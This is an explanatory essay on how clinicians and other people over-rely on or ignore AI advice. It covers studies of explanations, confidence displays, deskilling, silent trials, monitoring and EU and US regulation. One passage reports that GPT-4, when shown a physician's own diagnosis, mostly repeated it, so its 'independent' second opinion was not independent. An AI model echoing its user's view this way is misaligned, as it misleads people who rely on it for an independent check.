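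This also matters to the board, which hired an expert for her judgment but got arbitrary decisions on most of these choices. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, points out that an analysis can look sound and have correct code but depend on choices its author barely considered. If the board had known that the result depended on how the analyst measured productivity, it could have decided for itself which measure mattered.

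The problem grows when many analysts use the same model. Suppose two analysts, working separately, are each equally likely to choose either of two methods, so they agree half the time. If they instead use agents that share a preference and follow it 86% of the time, they agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A reader who takes their agreement as independent confirmation commits correlation neglect. Ordinary models have no coin flips in their instructions, but training may give them consistent preferences, which would push all their users in the same direction.

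The trial was small, and according to KIberblick the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither weakness could plausibly explain an effect of 72 points. Doctors might defer less, however, on questions that they know well and when they will be held accountable for their answers.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the comparison group was only 11 people, who had chosen not to use AI. The percentages therefore correspond to about six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent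 may differ in skill or effort from people who accept one. If even half of the gap is due to the agent, an analyst who avoided it to protect her independence would lose more than she gained. She would do better to use it for the code and make the four choices herself before asking for its opinion.

### The cost of ignoring a better diagnosis

Experiments with planted errors measure only the harm from following advice. Ignoring advice can be just as harmful when the model is better than the person. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. The main test simulated 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each simulation, the system or a doctor asked questions and ordered tests, saw the results, and then gave a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors,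 who could look things up.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays five roles. One keeps a ranked list of three possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the reasoning for consistency. One patient had weak legs, repeated falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, requested a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

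A generalist who saw the system's diagnosis but kept her own whenever they differed would gain nothing from it. The gap was smaller but still large on more typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

The doctors had some disadvantages. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The doctors' score also depends on the rules of the test. In June, Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) reported that 21 physicians averaged 20% on the same set of cases. According to the study's own data, much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying models, and the five roles add to it, so newer models will probably do better.

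Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Journals publish cases because they are unusual and were eventually solved, so every patient in the main test has a definite and often rare disease. Such a test cannot measure how often a system would suggest a rare disease such as scurvy for people who are only tired. The emergency cases partly address this problem because they are closer to what doctors ordinarily see.

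In a simulation, every question also gets a clear reply, but real patients forget when a pain began, leave out how much they drink or describe dizziness as weakness. Someone has to notice bruises before they can be recorded, and a patient may get worse while the doctor waits for a result. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to treatment that works, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

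These gaps are reasons to doubt that the system would score 83% in a clinic. They are weaker reasons to think that a generalist would do better there, because missing information makes diagnosis harder for doctors too. A doctor with a puzzling patient and access to a system this good should usually consult it. If it suggests a diagnosis she had not considered, she should treat that as a reason for further tests, even if she doubts it.

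### When patients ask the questions themselves

A model's knowledge helps patients only if they can get it from the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

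When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people without the models.

Users often left out important details from what they told the model, and even when the right condition appeared in its reply, they did not always include it in their own answer. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

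These models date from 2024, and a newer one may ask better questions before it answers. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Real patients know more about their symptoms than a written description contains, but they may be too frightened or confused to explain them well. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points between a model alone and the same model with a user means an exam score is a poor guide to how well a chatbot will help patients. The gap is smaller for doctors, because they know which details matter and can recognise the right diagnosis in a list. Microsoft's next study, planned with an American medical centre, will have real patients talk to MAI-DxO directly.

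## Displays, procedures and training that change reliance

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong outputs may also make them reject more correct ones. Suppose that after a hospital adds a warning to a tool's display, doctors accept 20 percentage points fewer of its wrong outputs and 5 points fewer of its correct ones, and that rejecting a wrong output always prevents an error while rejecting a correct one always causes an error. In an experiment where half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the warning prevents 100 errors and causes 25. In a clinic where 10% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it prevents 20 and causes 45. At these rates, the warning reduces total errors only if more than 20% of outputs are wrong. Experimenters often plant errors in a third or half of the outputs, so a remedy that reduced errors in an experiment could increase them in a clinic.

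### Heat maps and mazes

People who can see why a tool gave an output may be able to reject it when the reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six cases they also saw AI predictions, three of which came from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians were also shown images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

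Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgments were correct. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the true effect could range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

The researchers had expected the explanations to reveal that the model was biased, because they highlighted areas of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, Jabbour told The Hospitalist. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Even a clinician who notices a misplaced highlight still has to read the X-ray herself to find out whether the patient has pneumonia.

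In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

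Highlighting did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy, so the benefit outweighed any rejection of correct answers. A written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to check, did not reduce over-reliance. Higher pay for correct answers reduced it.

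Few medical explanations make mistakes easy to see. A written dose calculation makes them fairly easy to see because a pharmacist can redo each step, but a heat map does not. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The 0.8-point gain after heat maps were added could be due to chance.

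### Explanations in words

Language models can explain an output in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map but may also be more persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. An AI model correctly classified 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how many percentage points the model's help added to people's accuracy, depending on what came with the prediction.

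| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with larger gains in accuracy when the AI was right and larger losses when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the language model's explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the explanation raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, as it was here. But the gains seem to have come from people deferring more rather than checking better. People averaged 75.8% with the AI's help and would have scored 83% by accepting every prediction.

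The language model received the AI's prediction and then wrote reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong. When the AI had classified a harmless mole as melanoma, the language model wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

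Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on naming skin diseases from photographs alone. The AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. The researchers credit the physicians' expertise, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

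A language model's explanation did not improve the physicians' accuracy more than a prediction alone. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanation and 25.8 points with only a prediction, a difference that could be due to chance, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

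*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice, using 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from a diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and a ranked list of five diagnoses (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

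Radiologists accepted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it wrote out its steps and 25% to 31% when it gave only a diagnosis. These data don't support Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the steps helped radiologists spot errors, at least compared with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases against 75%, which may explain part of the gain. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, accepting 63% to 80% of its wrong top diagnoses. These rates are rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format.

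### When a confidence signal is wrong

A confidence display helps people who can't check every output focus on those most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

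Under the plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models would each rate their confidence in a recommendation. A colored light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. This would take only a few more queries per case.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the display did not change scores on cases with sound advice, it raised scores on cases with flawed advice by about 15 points. If it made physicians doubt some sound advice, the gain on flawed advice was larger, but lower scores on sound advice offset part of it. The group saw the benchmark figure and the light together, and the two may not have contributed equally.

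The design also favoured the light because the researchers had inserted the errors, so other models had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it highly, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself.

A light that turns red to warn that a recommendation may be wrong can be worse than no light if it misses many errors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and doctors catch four of these errors without the light. With it, they catch every error marked red but stop looking for others. They then catch seven errors if the light marks seven, but only two if it marks two.

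Doctors can also treat citations as a sign that an answer is reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

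| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 77% | 34% |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 35% | 92% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the support was not randomly assigned. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the difference between 8 of 23 physicians keeping a correct answer and 23 of 25 doing so is very large.

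Apparent support did carry some information. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. These figures imply that apparent support was about 1.9 times as common for correct answers as for wrong ones, which is fairly weak evidence that an answer is correct. A lack of apparent support was more informative, since it was about 3.6 times as common for wrong answers as for correct ones. A physician should therefore become much more doubtful of an answer when the sources don't seem to support it, but only a little more confident when they do.

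### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set lists the answers a tool has not ruled out at a chosen error rate, so a longer list signals more doubt. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with such sets than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the right answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), the sets were no better on easy images than showing the AI's top guess or guesses, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training data, especially when the sets were short.

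Some designs require people to choose from the tool's set of answers. In an experiment with 2,751 people, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that people performed better under this restriction than when they could choose any answer. The restriction prevents people from rejecting a list that contains the right answer, but it guarantees an error when the list omits it. A doctor treating the breathless patient whose list omitted a lung clot could not diagnose one. A hospital could reduce this risk by adding to the list any diagnosis too dangerous to miss, whatever its probability.

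These experiments used everyday images and text, not medical cases, so they are weak evidence about doctors. The radiologists who did badly with GPT-4 saw a list that always had five diagnoses, with no guarantee of how often it would include the correct one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list may discourage people from considering anything not on it, which could also happen with a prediction set.

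### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and its explanation immediately, but according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also accepted fewer correct ones. The experiment therefore did not establish that forcing improves decisions overall. People also tended to dislike the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

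Later experiments have tested whether it matters if people see the AI's prediction before or after making their own judgement. Xu and colleagues found that people's final accuracy on images was about the same either way. When the prediction came first, more people were right only on images the AI also got right. The increase was 8.4 points among the public, which could be due to chance, and 19 points among physicians who saw a language model's explanation. This is a crude measure of deference because it includes people who would have got the other images wrong anyway. In the earlier experiment with six breast radiologists, by contrast, the order made little difference to how often they accepted wrong recommendations.

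Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found a possible advantage in showing physicians the AI's analysis before they answer. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 16.

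One explanation is that physicians can anchor on their own first diagnosis and give too little weight to a better one. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped much more before physicians had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, so ignoring its advice was often a worse mistake than following it. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

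The physician's answer can also influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case and instructions to form its own opinion. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI went first. Its second opinion was therefore less independent than it appeared. A physician can avoid this by writing down her diagnosis, giving the AI only the case, and then comparing its answer with hers.

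Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds among participants who followed the instructions. The 57-second difference could be due to chance. An extra minute or so matters little for a difficult diagnosis, but it adds up for a radiologist with 100 normal scans to read. Answering first also records unaided judgments, which a hospital can use to find out whether a tool is changing correct answers or wrong ones.

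### Warnings and stated limitations

Warnings are easy to add, and their wording affects reliance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture, with suggestions from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read the error rate followed wrong suggestions less often than those who read the accuracy rate, although the two statements mean the same thing.

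In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped. In a third, people who had the AI and were warned still made more errors than people without it. The task was easy without help, so participants lost little by rejecting the AI's advice. The same warning could do harm in a task where the AI is better than its users. It is also unlikely to help people who can't tell which outputs are wrong, and warnings did not improve predictions in the earlier bail experiment with former jurors.

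More specific information about a tool's weaknesses may help people decide when to trust it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions and tested five ways of introducing the system. One introduction explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's output. Only this introduction reliably brought people's trust in individual predictions closer to the system's actual performance. It did not do the same for their trust in the system overall.

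The study measured trust, not decisions, so it cannot show whether these people would have made fewer mistakes. Trust can improve without changing behaviour, as with the clinicians who trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. A useful statement of limitations should also suggest an action. For example, a doctor who knows that blur affects a skin-cancer tool can take a sharper photograph.

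### Training and outcome feedback

General training in AI has not reliably prevented specific errors. The physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour course, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial did not compare them with untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Practice with feedback could teach people which kinds of output to doubt. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues offers some support for this, but the supporting comparisons were not randomised. Experience without feedback seems to teach little. Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants which of the AI's predictions were right, and participants' trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases.

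Staff get feedback slowly in ordinary work. If 10% of the flags in the lung-clot study were false, the median radiologist there would see a false flag about once every 20 months, too rarely to learn what false flags have in common. A hospital could instead collect past cases with known outcomes, including the tool's mistakes, and have staff practise on them.

Such a collection also needs many correct outputs, because staff who practise mainly on mistakes may learn to distrust the tool in general, which is the same problem a blunt warning causes. To find out whether training works, a hospital should test staff on new cases and count both the wrong outputs they accept and the correct ones they reject.

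### Losing the ability to work without the tool

People may become worse at a task they usually do with help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

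The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the AI made detection worse, this suggests something else had changed. The doctors may also have searched less carefully without the AI, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

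Experiments provide stronger evidence that working with a tool can affect later unaided judgments. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors as the AI after they stopped using it. In their 2026 experiments, a warning about errors also reduced this effect. But learning a tool's bias in a short, unfamiliar task is different from losing a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

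Even a real loss of skill would not by itself be a reason to stop using a tool. If doctors find more adenomas with AI than they ever did without it, patients benefit as long as the AI is available. The loss would matter when the system is down, when a doctor moves to a clinic that lacks it, or when she has to notice a growth the AI has missed.

Hospitals can schedule some work without the tool so that clinicians maintain their skills, but patients seen in those sessions may receive worse care if the tool is good. Practising on recorded cases avoids that risk, though it may not maintain every skill that a live examination requires. Regular unaided tests on recorded cases would also reveal any decline in skill, and the results would not depend on which patients came in that month.

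## Documentation, local testing and legal duties

Practice cases and confidence displays are useful only if somebody knows how often a tool is wrong about local patients. The vendor can provide some of that information in writing, but the hospital, court or agency has to collect the rest.

### What a user needs in writing

Descriptions of tools are often true but too vague to use. The table contrasts vague and usable wording for an imaginary sepsis tool.

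| Item | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Supports sepsis care" | Prompts a nurse to examine an adult inpatient; not for ruling sepsis out |
| Target | "Sepsis" | Organ damage plus orders for cultures and antibiotics, at any later point in the stay |
| Test population | "Validated on 200,000 visits" | Adults at four large referral hospitals, 2023–24; no children |
| Subgroup results | "Performs well in all groups" | Over-80s: flagged 41 of 70 cases, so sensitivity is probably between 47% and 69% |
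| Threshold | "Alerts for high-risk patients" | Alerts at 25; one flagged patient in seven has sepsis |
| Known failures | "Use clinical judgment" | Scores are unstable until the first blood count arrives |
| Last check | "Regularly monitored" | Version 2.1, this hospital, March 2026 |

Several existing formats cover much of this list. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany any trained model. Anthony Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) compares these cards to labels that give a tool's intended use, target population, known limits and results by subgroup. The Duke team that built Sepsis Watch also designed a one-page "model facts" label for clinicians. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish a prediction model or a test of one. It helps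 readers judge a study, but the product a hospital buys may be a later version with a different threshold.

A vendor cannot fill in the last row of the table or the local part of the threshold row. The same Epic score detects different shares of sepsis cases in Michigan and Georgia, so a hospital has to add its own page to the vendor's documentation.

Documents often leave out how uncertain the figures are. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026), complain that researchers usually report accuracy as a single number, often to two or three decimal places, with no range around it. An overall AUROC is also little guide to performance at the threshold a hospital will use. Cabitza and colleagues would prefer results at clinically relevant thresholds, recalculated for several plausible base rates. A hospital could then look up the results for the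 base rate closest to that of its own patients.

Few clinicians seem to read these documents while treating patients. Since January 2025, American rules have required makers of certified health-record software to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The information had to be in plain language and available to users directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). In October 2026 the responsible federal office decided to drop the requirement, partly because clinicians rarely opened the documents, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Most public comments on that part of the rule opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety.

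The commenters have the better argument. A nurse responding to an alert needs perhaps one sentence, such as "about one in seven patients with this alert has sepsis", and it should be in the alert itself. A committee choosing a tool needs all 31 facts, but perhaps only once a year. How often clinicians open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value, though it does show that a card alone will not change bedside care.

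### A silent trial, step by step

Before anyone acts on a tool's outputs, a hospital can run the tool silently, recording the outputs without showing them to staff. The London screening services did this with Google's mammography tool and found that the tool's old threshold would have recalled far too many women.

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis tool silently for 13 weeks. It has 10,000 visits in that time, 200 of them with sepsis.

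The team first checks that laboratory results reach the tool on time and in the right units, and that missing values don't appear as zeros, as they did in Allegheny County. Checking the inputs needs no outcome data and can catch a serious fault on the first day.

The team should write down its definition of sepsis before looking at any results, because the choice of definition can more than double the number of cases. It should then compare flags with outcomes for all patients, including those the tool did not flag. Suppose the tool flags 120 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 400 of the other 9,800. Its sensitivity is 60%, with a plausible range of about 53% to 67%, and 23% of its flags are correct. Only 80 of the 9,480 unflagged patients had sepsis, so reading a sample of 500 of their charts would find only about four of the missed cases.

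Calibration matters most for scores near the threshold, as Cabitza and colleagues argue. Suppose the hospital wants to act at a 10% risk of sepsis, which the vendor's figures match to a score of 30. If 18 of the 300 patients with scores around 30 turn out to have sepsis, the local risk at that score is about 6%, and probably between 4% and 9%. The hospital should then raise its threshold or recalibrate the tool. A hospital shouldn't assume that a diagnostic tool's calibration will carry over to a new base rate, although Cabitza and colleagues call calibration more "transportable" than measures such as positive predictive value.

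Results for subgroups will be rough. If 20 of the 200 patients with sepsis belong to one ethnic group and the tool flags nine of them, its sensitivity for that group is 45%, but the true figure could be from 26% to 66%. The team cannot tell from this whether the tool is worse for these patients, so the team should keep counting flagged and missed cases after the trial ends. Kelly accepts that some combinations of characteristics will produce groups too small to analyse.

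The hospital can now set its threshold by weighing misses against false alarms, as described earlier, and then check whether staff can handle the resulting alerts. The tool flagged 520 patients in 13 weeks, or about two per eight-hour shift. But if it calculates a score every 15 minutes and a flagged patient stays above the threshold for six hours, alerting on every high score would produce 24 alerts per patient and about 46 per shift. At five minutes each, these would take almost four hours of staff time per shift, compared with about ten minutes for one alert per patient. Muting repeats solves this but can hide an important alert, so the hospital should also use the silent data to compare muting rules. One option is to alert again only if the score rises by a set amount.

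If there are still too many alerts, the hospital can raise the threshold and accept more misses, or choose a response to each alert that takes less time. It should make that choice openly, because otherwise staff will make it themselves by ignoring some alerts.

Some tools need a different kind of test. A silent trial in a court cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released, so researchers still need the comparisons between judges described earlier. A hospital can keep a set of its own past cases with known answers and rerun the chatbot on them whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

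### Monitoring after the launch

The fastest warning signs come from data available before patient outcomes are known. The imaginary hospital expects about 40 flagged patients a week, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 60. A week with 80 flags is so unusual that it is a clear sign that the patients, the inputs or the software have changed.

A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45%, the hospital needs about 85 cases of sepsis, or five to six weeks of data. A hospital with two cases a week would need ten months.

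Kelly proposes that the developer and the hospital agree in advance on what counts as a breach of the promises made about the tool, and on who then has to act. One of his examples is a statistically significant rise in calibration error since launch. Agreeing in advance is sensible because it avoids arguments after a bad result. But statistical significance is a poor trigger by itself. A very large hospital will find significant changes that are too small to matter, while a small one may miss a dangerous change for a year. It would be better for the agreement to state how large a change matters and how many cases the hospital needs to detect it.

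Monitoring becomes harder once the tool changes treatment. Suppose that without early treatment 100 of 500 flagged patients would go into septic shock, and that the alerts prevent 40 of these cases. The records will show shock in 60 of the 500, or 12% instead of 20%, so the tool will appear to overestimate risk because the alerts prevented shock. If the vendor retrains it on these records, the new version will give similar patients lower scores. Some will then fall below the threshold and miss the early treatment that protected earlier patients, much as the pneumonia model would have led doctors to send patients with asthma home.

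A hospital can avoid this problem by introducing alerts on one ward at a time, in random order, and comparing wards with and without them. It can also hide alerts for a small random share of patients, though this is hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts help. If neither is possible, it can at least record what staff did after each alert and keep checking patients below the threshold, whose care the tool has changed least. These steps will reveal missed cases, but not how many flagged patients the alerts saved.

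### Hospitals with few cases

In a rural hospital with 1,200 visits and 24 cases of sepsis a year, a tool that flags 14 of the 24 could plausibly have a sensitivity anywhere from 39% to 76%. That range is almost useless for choosing between tools. But if the tool flags 47 of the 1,176 patients without sepsis, its false positive rate is 4%, give or take about one percentage point. A small hospital can therefore use a year of data to measure false alarms and staff workload well, but it has to get its estimate of sensitivity from elsewhere.

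A small hospital can best supplement its own data by pooling results with similar hospitals that use the same version, threshold and definition of sepsis. Ten hospitals of this size would have 240 cases a year between them. They should compare their results before pooling them, since an average could hide one site where the tool fails. A small hospital can also review every case the tool missed. Ten reviews are too few to give a reliable rate, but if three of the missed patients all had late blood results, that would point to a fixable fault.

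### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices, as well as tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending, prioritise emergency patients or help judges apply the law. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting tool such as Maven.

Three articles matter most to someone reading an output. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that help users interpret the output and that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which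 the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

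| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as courts, policing and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old sepsis tool for years without any of these protections, and its vendor would have a reason to avoid redesigning it.

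The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The regulation also made local testing for bias easier by letting organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, although only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

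For remote biometric identification, which includes many police facial recognition searches, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate. The second person adds little protection if both only compare the photographs, because the software selected that face for its resemblance to the one searched for.

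### American rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that excluded software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last condition, that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it.

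A mammography tool fails the first condition, so it counts as a device. A program that recommends a dose and shows its calculation may be exempt. The last condition is hard to meet for a score from a secret formula, because a list of inputs doesn't show how the formula weighted them. The last condition also depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, not on what busy doctors do with it. The experiments with heat maps showed that people can look at an explanation and still accept a wrong output.

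The FDA adopted its current interpretation on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe this as unusual for changes of this size. The head of the FDA presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

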